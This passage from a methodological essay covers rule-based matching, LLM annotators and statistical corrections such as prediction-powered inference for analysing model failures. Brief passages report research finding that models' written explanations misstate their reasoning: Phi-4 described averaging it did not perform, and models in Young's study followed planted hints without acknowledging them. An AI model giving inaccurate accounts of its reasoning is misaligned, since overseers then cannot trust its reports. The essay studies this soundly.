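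| mistakes | noun | are | complement |
| in | preposition | mistakes | modifier |
| the | determiner | essay | determiner |
| essay | noun | in | object |

spaCy has several ways to search a text. The guide spaCy's *Rule-based matching* describes one tool for long lists of fixed terms and another for sequences of tokens with chosen properties, such as a noun followed by a verb. Kundu and Barbosa used a third tool, the DependencyMatcher, which searches the tree. According to its documentation, spaCy's *DependencyMatcher*, a pattern starts from an anchor token and adds further tokens by their relation to those already in the pattern. A simplified pattern for the example could work as follows:

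1. Find a token whose dictionary form is "mistake" or "error". This is the anchor.
2. Look directly below the anchor for "grammatical". If it is there, record a mention of grammar mistakes.
3. Look directly below "grammatical" for a word joined to it. If that word is "spelling", record a mention of spelling mistakes.

Kundu and Barbosa's patterns could follow as many as five joined mentions in this way. A similar search below "mistakes" can find words like "several" or "numerous".

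They chose the parse because it generalises better than methods such as regular expressions, which search for sequences of characters. A regular expression for "grammatical mistakes" would miss the example because "and spelling" comes between the two words. One that allowed other words in between would find it, but would also match "The grammatical structure is sound, despite some factual mistakes". In the parse of that sentence, "grammatical" modifies "structure", so the dependency pattern correctly finds no match.

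Anyone can read the pattern, but the parser predicts the tree and may get it wrong. According to the online course Applied Language Technology, spaCy's English model was trained on news, broadcasts, telephone conversations and blogs. ChatGPT's explanations are mostly tidy prose, so the parser probably handles them well. But if it attached "spelling" directly to "mistakes" instead of to "grammatical", step 3 would find nothing, and the mention of spelling would not be counted unless another pattern covered that tree. A newer version of the parser may also produce a different tree, so researchers have to record the version they used for others to reproduce their counts.

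### Sentences that a simple pattern gets wrong

Suppose an explanation contains the sentence "There are no spelling mistakes in the essay". "Spelling" still depends on "mistakes", and so does "no". A pattern that checks only whether "spelling" depends on "mistakes" would record this praise as a complaint about spelling. The researcher could reject matches in which "no" depends on "mistakes", but "The essay is free of spelling mistakes" would need a separate rule. Kundu and Barbosa don't mention a check for negation.

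Paraphrases cause the opposite error. A rule that looks for "spelling" or "mistakes" would miss "Many words are misspelled". A pattern anchored on "mistake" or "error" would also miss "lack of proper punctuation", a criticism from one explanation in the paper's appendix. In another explanation, the essay has "some errors" in grammar, spelling and three other areas, but they don't significantly hinder understanding. The analyst has to decide whether "some" counts as a qualifier like "several".

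A researcher could measure how often such errors occur by calculating the patterns' precision (the share of matches that are correct) and their recall, or sensitivity (the share of real mentions that the patterns find). Kundu and Barbosa do not report either measure.

There is some reason to doubt the patterns' recall, because Kundu and Barbosa wrote them after reading 60 randomly chosen ChatGPT explanations. The patterns detect mentions of spelling in about 27% of ChatGPT's explanations across the study's two tasks, so a sample of 60 would contain about 16 such explanations. A phrasing that appears in 2% of all explanations would have a 30% chance of being absent from the sample.

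### What the three groups showed

For the first task, 1,783 grade 8 pupils had each written a letter to a newspaper about the effects of computers. Kundu and Barbosa sorted the explanations into those that didn't mention spelling mistakes, those with a plain mention, and those with a qualified mention, with a word such as "several". They then compared the groups using a spelling checker's count of misspelled words in each essay.

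| Model | Mention of spelling mistakes | Essays | Average misspellings | Average grade (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | None | 1,546 | 8.16 | 1.91 |
| ChatGPT | Plain | 65 | 12.14 | 1.91 |
| ChatGPT | Qualified | 172 | 13.53 | 1.78 |
| Llama 2 | None | 1,598 | 8.58 | 3.63 |
| Llama 2 | Plain | 148 | 9.80 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2 | Qualified | 37 | 15.23 | 2.62 |

Kundu and Barbosa conclude that both models pay close attention to spelling in their explanations and use qualifiers carefully. The evidence on spelling is good. Essays had more spelling mistakes when ChatGPT's explanations mentioned them, and a different checker gave the same result, so the patterns must be detecting a real difference. The evidence on qualifiers is weaker, because ChatGPT's plain and qualified groups differ by only 1.4 misspellings and the plain group is small. When Kundu and Barbosa repeated the analysis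 with the newer Llama 3, essays with a plain mention had slightly more misspellings than those with a qualified one (13.48 against 12.97).

The comparison of averages would probably still hold if the patterns missed a fair number of mentions, but the counts would be wrong. If the patterns found only half of ChatGPT's mentions, and the missed ones came from similar essays, another 237 explanations would move out of the "none" group. The average for the remaining essays would fall from 8.16 to about 7.3 misspellings, which would strengthen the conclusion. But the share of explanations that mention spelling would double, from 13% to 27%. Knowing the patterns' recall is therefore far more important for a study that reports how often a reason occurs than for one that compares averages between groups.

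A mention of spelling in an explanation may have little to do with the grade. ChatGPT's average grade was the same with a plain mention as with none. With a qualified mention it was only 0.13 lower, though the grades were already so low that they had little room to fall. On the study's other task, a story about patience graded out of 15, ChatGPT's average was 2.32 without a mention, 2.44 with a plain one and 1.39 with a qualified one. A single category for all mentions of spelling would have hidden this difference between plain and qualified mentions.

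Even the drop with qualified mentions doesn't prove that spelling lowered the grade, since essays with many misspellings may also be worse in other ways. Rules sort an explanation by what it states, even if that isn't the model's real reason. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) counts keywords in the explanations of models that judge pairs of answers, and treats the counts only as supporting evidence. Some judges mentioned an answer's citations but still called the pair a tie, so the citations apparently didn't decide the verdict.

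### One model's wording and another model's explanations

Kundu and Barbosa also applied the patterns they had written for ChatGPT to Llama 2's explanations. If Llama 2 phrases its criticism differently, the patterns will miss more of it, and a difference in wording will look like a difference in the models' grading criteria.

The patterns matched mentions of spelling in 13.3% of ChatGPT's explanations on the first task and 10.4% of Llama 2's. Suppose they had no false matches but matched 80% of the ChatGPT explanations that mention spelling and 60% of the Llama 2 ones. The true shares would be about 16.6% and 17.3%, so Llama 2 would mention spelling slightly more often. A researcher can't rule this out without measuring recall separately for each model.

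Llama 2's plain mentions also look odd. Of its three groups, this one had the highest average grade and the most positive tone, and its essays had on average only about one more misspelling than those with no mention. Some of these mentions may be negated or softened, such as "The essay has few spelling mistakes". Reading the 148 explanations to check would take an afternoon.

### Why researchers choose rules

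The main argument for rules here is that they don't bring in a second model's preferences. They apply the same test to every system's explanations, which avoids the bias some language models show towards their own output. However, no published study of model-written explanations seems to give avoiding model bias as its reason for using rules. Kundu and Barbosa justify their choice by comparing it with regular expressions, not with a language model.

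In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) had four small language models recommend ten items to invented groups of four people, based on each person's ratings, and explain how they had chosen them. The researchers then used keyword rules to sort the explanations by the procedure they described, such as averaging the ratings. They chose rules because the explanations were formulaic and the key terms predictable, which allowed "controlled, interpretable classification". The matching tolerated small spelling differences, and a separate check caught negations such as "did not average".

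Waterschoot and colleagues also labelled 100 explanations by hand and compared their labels with those the rules assigned, obtaining a Cohen's kappa of 0.76. This is better validation than Kundu and Barbosa provide, although a sample of 100 spread over four models can't show whether the rules worked less well for one of them.

Waterschoot and colleagues' study also shows how to check a stated reason without asking another model. Microsoft's Phi-4 described averaging in 94.4% of its explanations for lists of 75 items. Everyone had rated every item, so averaging would have given the same ranking as adding up the ratings. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with that ranking, Phi-4's recommendations scored 0.81. Phi-4 evidently didn't do exactly what its explanations described, but the researchers could learn this only by comparing the recommendations with the ratings.

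Researchers concerned about a model's bias may still use it. *Governance by Evidence* (2025), a study of the data used in decision-tree models, used an OpenAI model to extract and categorise details from publications. The study warns that such a model may be biased towards certain phrasings or English-only terms, which could distort counts and comparisons between groups. To address this, it used a fixed output format, recorded the prompts and model versions, and had people check samples.

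Repeatability and ease of inspection are stronger arguments for rules, within limits. A rule that misses "misspelled" will miss it every time, but the researcher can find the gap by reading the rule, correct it, and rerun the whole analysis in seconds. A prompt is also readable, but it doesn't show why a model assigned a particular label.

*Against LLM maximalism*, an essay from Explosion, the company that makes spaCy, criticises giving a language model an entire task in one prompt. It argues, mainly on engineering grounds, that the resulting system is slow, expensive and hard to change. Suppose a company uses one prompt to summarise the online posts that mention its products, and later adds another to list those posts. The two prompts will probably pick out somewhat different posts, so the summary won't match the list. With a separate component for finding mentions, both would use the same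 posts.

Explosion suggests using a language model to build a prototype and draft training data, then training a smaller model for the final system, reserving rules for cases that someone can list completely. It doesn't give model bias as a reason, and its advice could preserve that bias, because it suggests training the smaller model directly on the language model's predictions if they seem accurate enough. The smaller model would then learn any systematic errors in those predictions, as in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation. Explosion also has an interest in the matter, and its arguments about cost and speed have weakened since the essay appeared, when its example code was for OpenAI's old Davinci model.

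### Rules and a model on the same 10,276 texts

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, directly compares rules and language models on the same texts. Twelve open-weight models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Young selected the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer and measured how often its written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

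One method used 38 regular expressions for phrases such as "the professor suggested". Another sent the texts that these expressions didn't match to three language models, which decided by majority vote. The third used only Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the share of texts that each method counted as acknowledging the hint.

| Model that wrote the reasoning | Regular expressions | Expressions plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
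|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 37.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |

The regular expressions and Claude differ by less than five percentage points overall, but this figure combines large differences in opposite directions. When the models are ranked by how often they acknowledged hints, Qwen3.5-27B comes first using the regular expressions but seventh using Claude's verdicts, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third.

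Young's examples show how the rules could count a false acknowledgement or miss a real one. In one, the model wrote "The professor suggested answer B", then described its own analysis and also arrived at B. The regular expressions counted this as an acknowledgement, but Claude did not, because the text presented the analysis as the reason for the answer. In another, a hint was hidden in data attached to the question, and the model wrote that answer D best fitted "the expected format". The rules missed this because it contained none of the listed keywords, but Claude took it as an indirect reference to the hint.

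Adding the panel raised Nemotron's figure by 30 points but Qwen's by only 1.4, which suggests that rules can suit one model's wording much better than another's. Kundu and Barbosa's reuse of patterns carries this risk. Some caution is necessary because the paper's figures for the regular expressions don't all agree. The figures average about 74% across the individual models but about 82% across the five types of hint.

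The comparison can't show which method was more accurate, because Young had no human labels. The methods also measured different things, since the regular expressions looked for a mention of the hint, while Claude judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. Young regards both as defensible measures and recommends reporting the range between them. To compare rules and models as annotators, a researcher would have to ask Claude only whether the text mentions the hint, then have people answer the same question for a sample.

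For a failure analysis, this difference in questions may matter more than the difference in tools. Rules can detect fairly well whether an explanation mentions spelling, but determining whether it gives spelling as the reason for the grade requires interpreting the whole text. A pattern for the word "because" would capture only part of that.

Cost gives little reason to prefer either method at this scale. The regular expressions were free to run, and Claude's verdicts cost $48.99, or about half a cent each. Paying an analyst to spend hours writing patterns would usually cost more than that, so rules save money mainly when someone reuses them on very large collections.

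### Who chooses the patterns

Replacing a model with rules moves some of the judgement to the analyst. Kundu and Barbosa looked for grammar, spelling, punctuation and capitalization because the grading instructions included them and the explanations often mentioned them. Their patterns could not have detected any other common justification for ChatGPT's harsh grades, such as a lack of detail. DISCERN and the qualitative judge can at least propose a category nobody expected.

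An analyst who suspects a particular cause may also write more patterns for it than for other causes. If "misreading the question" has 20 patterns and "faulty arithmetic" has five, misreading may seem more common simply because the patterns find more of it. This bias is easier to see than a language model's if the analyst publishes the patterns.

In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium judge whether edits to Wikipedia articles were biased or neutral, and explain their answers. The researchers then trained a simple statistical model to predict from the words in each explanation whether the judgement was correct. They did not choose the words in advance, but gave more weight to those that were rare in other explanations. The model's predictions were right about 80% of the time. Explanations that pointed to a highly subjective word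 such as "sadly" tended to accompany correct judgements.

The researchers still had to read examples to understand the errors. In one, GPT-4 labelled an edit biased and cited the word "hypocrite", although the edit only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. Ashkinaze and colleagues concluded that the models sometimes relied too much on subjective words. A list of suspected causes might not have included this pattern.

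But the 80% may be too high. The 5,358 explanations cover only 300 edits, each judged up to 18 times by different combinations of model and prompt. The researchers split the explanations into training and test sets, apparently without keeping those for the same edit together. The statistical model may therefore have learned that "hypocrite" belongs to an edit the language models usually get wrong, rather than anything general about their explanations.

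### Rules drafted by a language model

A language model can also write the rules. mySociety, a British charity that runs websites about politics and public information, tried this in August 2025 on motions that members of parliament use to signal their interests. As mySociety's *Using LLMs to write text classification rules* describes, an OpenAI model first assigned topics to 2,000 motions, half for developing the rules and half for testing them. The program then repeated the following steps:

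1. Compare the topics that the current rules assign with those from the OpenAI model.
2. For each missing topic, have a language model write a regular expression that would assign it.
3. For each wrongly assigned topic, have the language model rewrite the expressions that caused it.
4. Stop when no differences remain.

At first the process got stuck because the model kept writing rules that were too general and then trying to narrow them. It worked better after mySociety reduced the number of topics and chose ones that keywords could plausibly identify. The final set had about 1,500 regular expressions for eight topics.

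On the 1,000 test motions, the rules assigned 230 topics correctly, missed 73 and wrongly assigned 41, giving a precision of 85% and a recall of 76%. By design, they had no errors left on the motions used to develop them. Of the 73 missed topics, 33 were environmental, the subject that had prompted the project. mySociety found most of the wrongly assigned topics understandable, because the motions contained environmental keywords, though only as part of longer lists.

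These figures measure agreement with the OpenAI model, not with people. If that model tends to fail to label motions about flooding as environmental, the loop will remove any rule that correctly includes them. The rules run without a language model and give the same answer every time, but they reproduce the original model's biases as far as regular expressions can. Anyone who chose this method to avoid model bias would need people to label at least the test motions.

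The rules are also harder to inspect than they look. mySociety is right that they are not a black box, since a person can trace any label to the expression that produced it, but few people will read 1,500 expressions to see whether they favour some way of writing. The gain in speed is more certain, as the rules sorted 13,000 motions in four seconds after a rewrite in a faster programming language.

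mySociety suggests a further combination, in which rules quickly select possible matches and a language model then removes the false ones. This would help with the 41 wrongly assigned topics but not with the 73 missed ones, because the language model would never see motions that the rules had passed over. For this design, the rules should therefore be deliberately broad.

*Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) describes a tool that relies more on the model. The tool displays biased associations in generated text. A part-of-speech filter first selects the nouns and adjectives, and a helper model then categorises them, because fixed dictionaries miss meanings that depend on context. Users can correct the categories, and the tool adds their corrections to the helper model's later prompts. This method handles ambiguous words better than a list does, but a second model's preferences again influence the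 categories.

### Rules that select failures and people who sort them

FLARE, the study of election texts by Madhavan and colleagues, selected failures with a rule and had people categorise them. GPT-4 Turbo classified each text six times with each prompt. A text counted as "Inconclusive" if none of the six answers had the required form of a valid label followed by an explanation. The researchers then categorised the failures by consensus and report no measure of their agreement beforehand.

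Parsing errors made up 70.8% of the failures with the few-shot prompt, but this figure depends partly on how strict the parsing rule was. A rule that ignored the extra first word in answers like "Classification: Conspiracy" would reduce the number of failures without any change in the model. Madhavan and colleagues defend the strict rule on the grounds that such deviations disrupt automated systems. That is reasonable for a developer whose software can't handle them, but the figure is a poor measure of how well GPT-4 Turbo understood the texts.

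The figure also depends on judgement. By the stated rule, all 533 failures broke the required format, so a broken format alone can't distinguish parsing errors from the other six categories. In one case under "Misclassification", five of the six answers correctly identified the text as an attempt to discredit someone, yet the final result was "Inconclusive". The text should not have counted as a failure if those answers had the required form, and it could equally have gone under "Parsing Error" if they didn't.

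## Correcting a model's labels with a human-labelled sample

Rules and annotator models both mislabel some failures, but a researcher can correct a category's count without improving the tool. The annotator model labels every failure, and people label a random sample. The researcher uses the model's average error on that sample to estimate the total error in its count, then subtracts that estimate from the count.

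Survey statisticians have long used this idea. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to machine-learning models, and *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) developed a related method, design-based supervised learning. Neither method assumes that the annotator model is accurate. If the sample is random and the human labels are right, an inaccurate model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

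### A worked example

For the share of failures in one category, prediction-powered inference uses this formula:

estimated share = model's share among all failures − (model's share in the sample − human share in the sample)

Suppose an annotator model labels 30% of 10,000 failures "ambiguous input". The researcher draws a separate random sample of 200 failures from the same source, and both the model and people label them.

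| | People: ambiguous | People: not ambiguous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: ambiguous | 38 | 24 | 62 |
| Model: not ambiguous | 6 | 132 | 138 |
| Total | 44 | 156 | 200 |

In the sample, the model assigns 31% of explanations to the category and humans assign 22%, so the model overcounts by 9 percentage points. Subtracting 9 points from the model's 30% for the full set gives a corrected estimate of 21%.

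To find the standard error, score each failure in the sample as +1 if the model wrongly included it, −1 if the model wrongly left it out, and 0 if the model was right. The variance of these scores is 30/200 − 0.09² ≈ 0.142. The variance of the model's labels on the 10,000 failures is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Each is divided by its number of failures:

standard error = √(0.142 / 200 + 0.21 / 10,000) ≈ 0.027

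The corrected estimate is therefore 21%, with a standard error of about 2.7 points. The 200 human labels alone would give 22%, with a standard error of about 2.9 points. Reaching 2.7 points with human labels alone would take about 235 of them, so adding the model's 10,000 labels reduces the standard error about as much as adding 35 human labels.

That is a small gain in precision, and more model labels would hardly increase it. Even a million would add only as much precision as about 42 human labels, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 failures used to measure the error. The larger benefit is removing bias. The uncorrected 30% has a standard error of less than half a point but is probably about nine points too high.

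### How much weight to give the model

The correction can also make an estimate worse. Suppose the model had wrongly included 32 failures instead of 24 and wrongly left out 14 instead of 6. The totals would still be 62 and 44, and the estimate would still be 21%. But the standard error would be about 3.4 points, so the human-labelled sample alone would have given a more precise estimate.

A follow-up method, *PPI++* (2023), reduces this risk by adjusting how much the model's labels affect the estimate. The original formula can be rearranged as the human share plus the difference between the model's share for the full set and its share for the sample, which here is 22 + (30 − 31) = 21. The model labelled slightly more of the sample "ambiguous" than of the full set, so the sample probably contains slightly too many ambiguous failures.

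Subtracting a full point is too much, though, because people agreed with only 61% of the model's "ambiguous" labels and also found ambiguity in 4% of the other failures. Each extra "ambiguous" label therefore corresponds to about 0.57 extra ambiguous failures. A weight of about 0.56, which also allows for the limited number of model labels, gives an estimate of 21.4%.

The standard error then falls to about 2.3 points, and the model's labels are worth about 130 extra human ones instead of 35. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the formulas behind these figures and a rule of thumb for planning a study. The share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the model's labels and people's, about 0.40 in this example.

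*PPI++* describes the method with an adjusted weight as essentially never worse than using human labels alone. That holds for large samples, but the researcher also has to estimate the weight from the human labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that with few human labels, the method can do worse than human labels alone unless the model's labels correlate strongly enough with people's. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) adds that the gains are often small in practice.

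### Design-based supervised learning

Prediction-powered inference uses the annotator model's labels as they are. Design-based supervised learning first trains a second, simpler model on the human-labelled sample. This model predicts the human label from the annotator model's label and other information, such as the length of the text or the system that produced it. If the annotator model overuses "ambiguous input" mainly on short texts, the second model can learn to allow for that.

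The second model may also be wrong, so the method corrects its predictions:

corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of being chosen for human labelling

The last part applies only to failures that people labelled. For the others, the corrected label is simply the prediction.

Suppose the second model predicts a 60% chance of ambiguity for each of 1,000 similar failures, but only 40% are really ambiguous. People label a random 2% and find 8 ambiguous and 12 not. Each of the 980 unlabelled failures gets a value of 0.6. The 8 ambiguous ones get 0.6 + 0.4 / 0.02 = 20.6, and the 12 unambiguous ones get 0.6 − 0.6 / 0.02 = −29.4. These values make no sense for a single failure, but the average over all 1,000 is exactly 0.4.

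To keep the second model from memorising the human labels, the researcher splits the data into parts, usually five. The prediction for each failure comes from a model trained on the parts that don't include that failure.

Egami and colleagues tested how well the method estimates category shares in 17 datasets of about 500 texts each, using 100 human labels per dataset and an older open model, Flan-UL2. On a toxicity dataset, the typical error was 34.9 points with Flan-UL2 alone, 5.0 with human labels alone and 4.9 with the correction. On a misinformation dataset, where Flan-UL2 was more accurate, the typical error was 5.0 points with human labels alone and 4.3 with the correction. Most of the improvement over the uncorrected model therefore came from the human labels themselves.

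### Comparing systems and fitting regressions

Both methods also work for regressions, which estimate how a label varies with features such as the system or the length of a text. In design-based supervised learning, the researcher runs the regression on the corrected labels instead of the human ones. In prediction-powered inference, the researcher measures how the model's mistakes shift the regression's results and removes that shift.

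Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, a guide for economists revised that December, describe a simple version for linear regression. The researcher runs one regression on the model's labels and another on the model's errors in the human-labelled sample, then subtracts the second result from the first. (Their printed formula has a plus sign, but by their own definition of the error it should be a minus.)

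In the earlier example, calculation errors made up 20% of failures for both system A and system B. The annotator model put the share at 22% for A and 16% for B, because B's brief answers hid its mistakes. With a large enough human-labelled sample, the researcher would find that the model overcounts calculation errors by 2 points for A and undercounts them by 4 points for B. Correcting each system's share by its own error removes the 6-point gap. Subtracting the same average error from both shares would leave the gap unchanged.

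Comparing two systems' shares takes more human labels than estimating one share. With 2,000 failures and 200 human labels per system, the corrected difference between A and B would have a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 4.0 using the human labels alone. A real difference of four or five points could easily go undetected.

### Which method does better

Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared both methods with human labels alone. They used four datasets:

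- 11,914 Amazon reviews, labelled positive or negative
- 10,000 newspaper articles, labelled by whether they appeared in *The Guardian* or *The Sun*
- 10,000 short biographies, labelled by gender
- a balanced subset of 5,676 German tweets, labelled offensive or not

The annotators were Phi-4, DeepSeek v3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a fine-tuned version of the older model BERT. For each dataset, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that related the label to four features, such as the number of words. They treated the result from the full set of human labels as the truth, then tried to recover it with fewer human labels. They repeated each test 250 times and used at least 200 human labels, because the corrections became unstable below that.

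Averaged over datasets and annotators, prediction-powered inference had a lower error than human labels alone at every sample size. Design-based supervised learning had a clearly lower error than both, except when people had labelled nearly all the texts. In a second experiment, the researchers fixed the number of human labels at 200, 1,000 or 5,000 and added more model-labelled texts. Both corrections beat human labels alone each time, and more model labels tended to help.

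On the newspaper articles, however, design-based supervised learning did worse than both prediction-powered inference and human labels alone at every sample size. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues ruled out several technical causes but couldn't explain the result. Agreement between the model's labels and the human ones didn't predict it, so a researcher would have had no obvious warning. Prediction-powered inference seems the safer choice for someone who can't test both.

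The benchmark also makes labelling look easier than it is in failure analysis. Which newspaper published an article is a matter of record, but people may disagree about whether a label such as "ambiguous input" applies.

Ludwig and colleagues had good results with fewer labels. They used 10,000 US Congressional bills whose topics trained people had already coded, and labels from four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini. In each of 1,000 simulations per setup, they drew 5,000 bills and treated only 250 as having human labels. Uncorrected results were often badly biased, while corrected ones were nearly unbiased and on average more precise than results from the human labels alone. The results were similar with only 125 human labels. The regressions were simpler than the benchmark's, which probably explains why a smaller sample was enough.

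These results are more encouraging than the earlier comparison of 21 remedies, in which corrections often missed real effects. That comparison counted wrong conclusions at a significance threshold, whereas these results are based on how far the estimates were from the truth. A correction can bring an estimate closer to the truth but still leave it too imprecise to show an effect.

### Newer models

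In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested corrections with GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B. They asked each model for the probability of every category instead of a single label. They compared corrections that used these probabilities with corrections that used only the most likely category. The table shows the typical error of the regression results for Qwen3-32B, in percentage points.

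| Method | Opinion in news sentences | Hate speech in comments | Types of protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's labels, uncorrected | 12.27 | 3.26 | 3.41 |
| Human labels alone | 12.35 | 5.23 | 5.19 |
| Prediction-powered, labels | 12.40 | 6.25 | 5.40 |
| Prediction-powered, probabilities | 9.82 | 5.62 | 4.53 |
| Design-based, labels | 11.51 | 4.81 | 4.40 |
| Design-based, probabilities | 11.30 | 4.78 | 4.30 |

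Using the model's probabilities instead of its labels improved both corrections in all nine combinations of model and dataset. If a model gives "ambiguous input" a probability of 0.55 for one failure and 0.99 for another, both failures get the same label, and a correction that uses only the labels loses the difference. Keeping the probabilities requires no extra human work.

With plain labels, prediction-powered inference did slightly worse here than human labels alone. Wang and Li used the original version of the method, which gives the model full weight. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues used the standard software package with its default settings, which may have adjusted the weight and led to their better results.

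On hate speech and protests, Qwen's uncorrected labels had the lowest error. When a model's bias is small, correcting its labels can add more random error than the bias it removes. This is a fair argument against correcting a good model's labels, but a researcher needs human labels to find out that the bias is small. Researchers also can't get a reliable margin of error from uncorrected labels.

### Choosing which failures people label

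A random sample includes many easy failures that the model almost certainly labelled correctly. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2025), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, developed confidence-driven inference to direct human effort to the harder ones:

1. GPT-4o labels each text and then states how likely its label is to be correct.
2. People label a first batch, and a small model learns how GPT-4o's stated confidence relates to its actual errors.
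3. Texts with a larger expected error get a higher chance of human labelling, and the small model is updated as more labels come in.
4. The final estimate weights each human label by the inverse of the text's chance of being chosen. A text with a 10% chance counts ten times and one with a 50% chance counts twice.

The weighting prevents the hard texts from distorting the estimate. The method also adjusts GPT-4o's overall influence, as *PPI++* does.

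Gligorić and colleagues tested this on requests labelled for politeness, headlines about global warming and news articles labelled for political leaning. The table shows how much each method increased the effective number of human labels when people had labelled 500 texts. The last column shows how often a 90% confidence interval based only on GPT-4o's labels contained the true value.

| Quantity | Confidence-driven | Simple correction | GPT-4o alone |
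|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | +30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of words like "we" on politeness | +319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between words like "proven" and agreement that warming is serious | +103% | +14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | +30% | +21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | +64% | +61% | 90% |

Confidence-driven inference needed at least 25% fewer human labels than human labelling alone to reach the same precision. Its advantage over the simple correction, which sampled texts at random and gave GPT-4o full weight, may come partly from adjusting that weight rather than from choosing which texts humans label. This advantage was small for the shares of articles, which are closest to the counts in a failure analysis.

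GPT-4o's labels agreed with human labels more closely on the global warming headlines than on the other two datasets, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, but the relationship estimated from its labels alone still had the wrong sign.

Confidence-driven inference depends on how well the model's stated confidence tracks its errors. If the model is often confident when wrong, the method selects the wrong texts for people to label and can do worse than random sampling. A failure analysis also has many categories, and the failures that are most informative about "ambiguous input" may not be very informative about "calculation error".

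### When the correction fails

All these methods require every failure to have a known, non-zero chance of being labelled by a person. Suppose people label the 200 shortest failures because they are quick to read, and the model overcounts "ambiguous input" by only 3 points on short failures. The corrected estimate would be 27% instead of 21%, and nobody could detect the error from the numbers. Skipping failures that are hard to judge, as Chirkova and colleagues did when testing the qualitative judge, has a similar effect.

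A researcher can also bias the correction by using the same random sample to refine the prompt. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the model's predictions must be independent of the data used for the correction. If someone rewrites a prompt until it does well on the 200 human-labelled failures, the model will probably make mistakes at a higher rate on the other 10,000, and the error measured on the 200 will be too small. Ludwig and colleagues suggest using the sample both to choose a prompt and to correct the result. That is probably harmless when choosing between a few prompts, but anyone who tries dozens should use separate labels to choose between them.

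Another mistake is to keep labelling until the result looks precise enough. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) points out that ordinary confidence intervals then generally lose their guarantee, and proposes intervals that allow for early stopping. Fixing the sample size in advance is simpler.

The correction can be unreliable for rare categories, even with a random sample. "Error Detection Failure" makes up 0.7% of the errors in ErrorAtlas, so a sample of 200 would contain one or two real cases on average and would have about a 25% chance of containing none. If people found no real cases and the model had wrongly put two of the 200 failures (1.0%) in the category, the corrected share would be 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3%, which is impossible.

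Sampling more heavily from the failures that the model put in the category helps people find wrong labels there, but not cases that the model missed. In ErrorAtlas, the category has only about 49 errors, so people could easily read them all, and might find that 30 belong there. They would still have to look for missed cases among the other 7,000 errors. If they read 200 of those and find one, it represents 35 missed cases, and the estimate rises from 30 to 65. A researcher who wants a reliable count of a rare category needs a much larger sample, and otherwise should report only that the category exists.

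The correction also can't resolve disagreement about what a category means. Suppose a second person labels the same 200 failures and finds 60 ambiguous ones instead of 44. The corrected share is then 29% instead of 21%, and the standard error doesn't account for the difference, because it is calculated as if each person's labels were correct. Wang and Li make the related point that no correction removes errors in the human labels. Two people should therefore label the sample independently. If their corrected estimates differ widely, the category needs a clearer definition before the count is of much use.

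### Showing people the model's suggestions

Reading 200 failures from scratch is slow, so researchers might instead show people the model's labels and ask them to fix the mistakes. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested the effects of this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, the experiment mentioned earlier, which collected 7,000 annotations from 350 crowdworkers. The figures below come from an earlier version of the study, which reports 410 annotators.

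In the main experiment, crowdworkers read 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 and vaccines in New York and marked which of 20 themes each one contained. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted as present if at least three chose it. Some groups saw no suggestions, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, either as text or already highlighted on the screen.

Without suggestions, the majority of annotators chose only 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had assigned. With suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent this increase. The share of GPT-4's themes that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38% when the themes were already highlighted, so high agreement between annotators would not have revealed the influence of the suggestions.

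GPT-4's average F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers scored it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. Without suggestions, people assigned 4 excerpts to "Basing decisions on data", making it the rarest of three personal motives for vaccination. With suggestions, they assigned 19, and it tied for second place. People also took longer with suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 without them, although those who saw suggestions also had to rate them.

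Some of the suggestions may have been right, since people can easily overlook a theme in a list of 20. But the correction needs human labels that are independent of the model's. If the people in the worked example had seen the model's labels and accepted half of its mistakes, they would have labelled 53 failures "ambiguous" instead of 44, and the corrected share would be 25.5% instead of 21%. The standard error would also fall from 2.7 to 2.0 percentage points, so the estimate would seem more precise even though it was less accurate.

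The annotators were crowdworkers doing a subjective task, and experts may be less influenced by suggestions. In a failure analysis, people should label from the original input and output, without seeing the model's labels or the interpreter model's explanation. Someone who reads in an explanation that a system "misunderstood the ambiguous request" will probably choose "ambiguous input" even if the model's label is hidden.

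### When the categories came from the model

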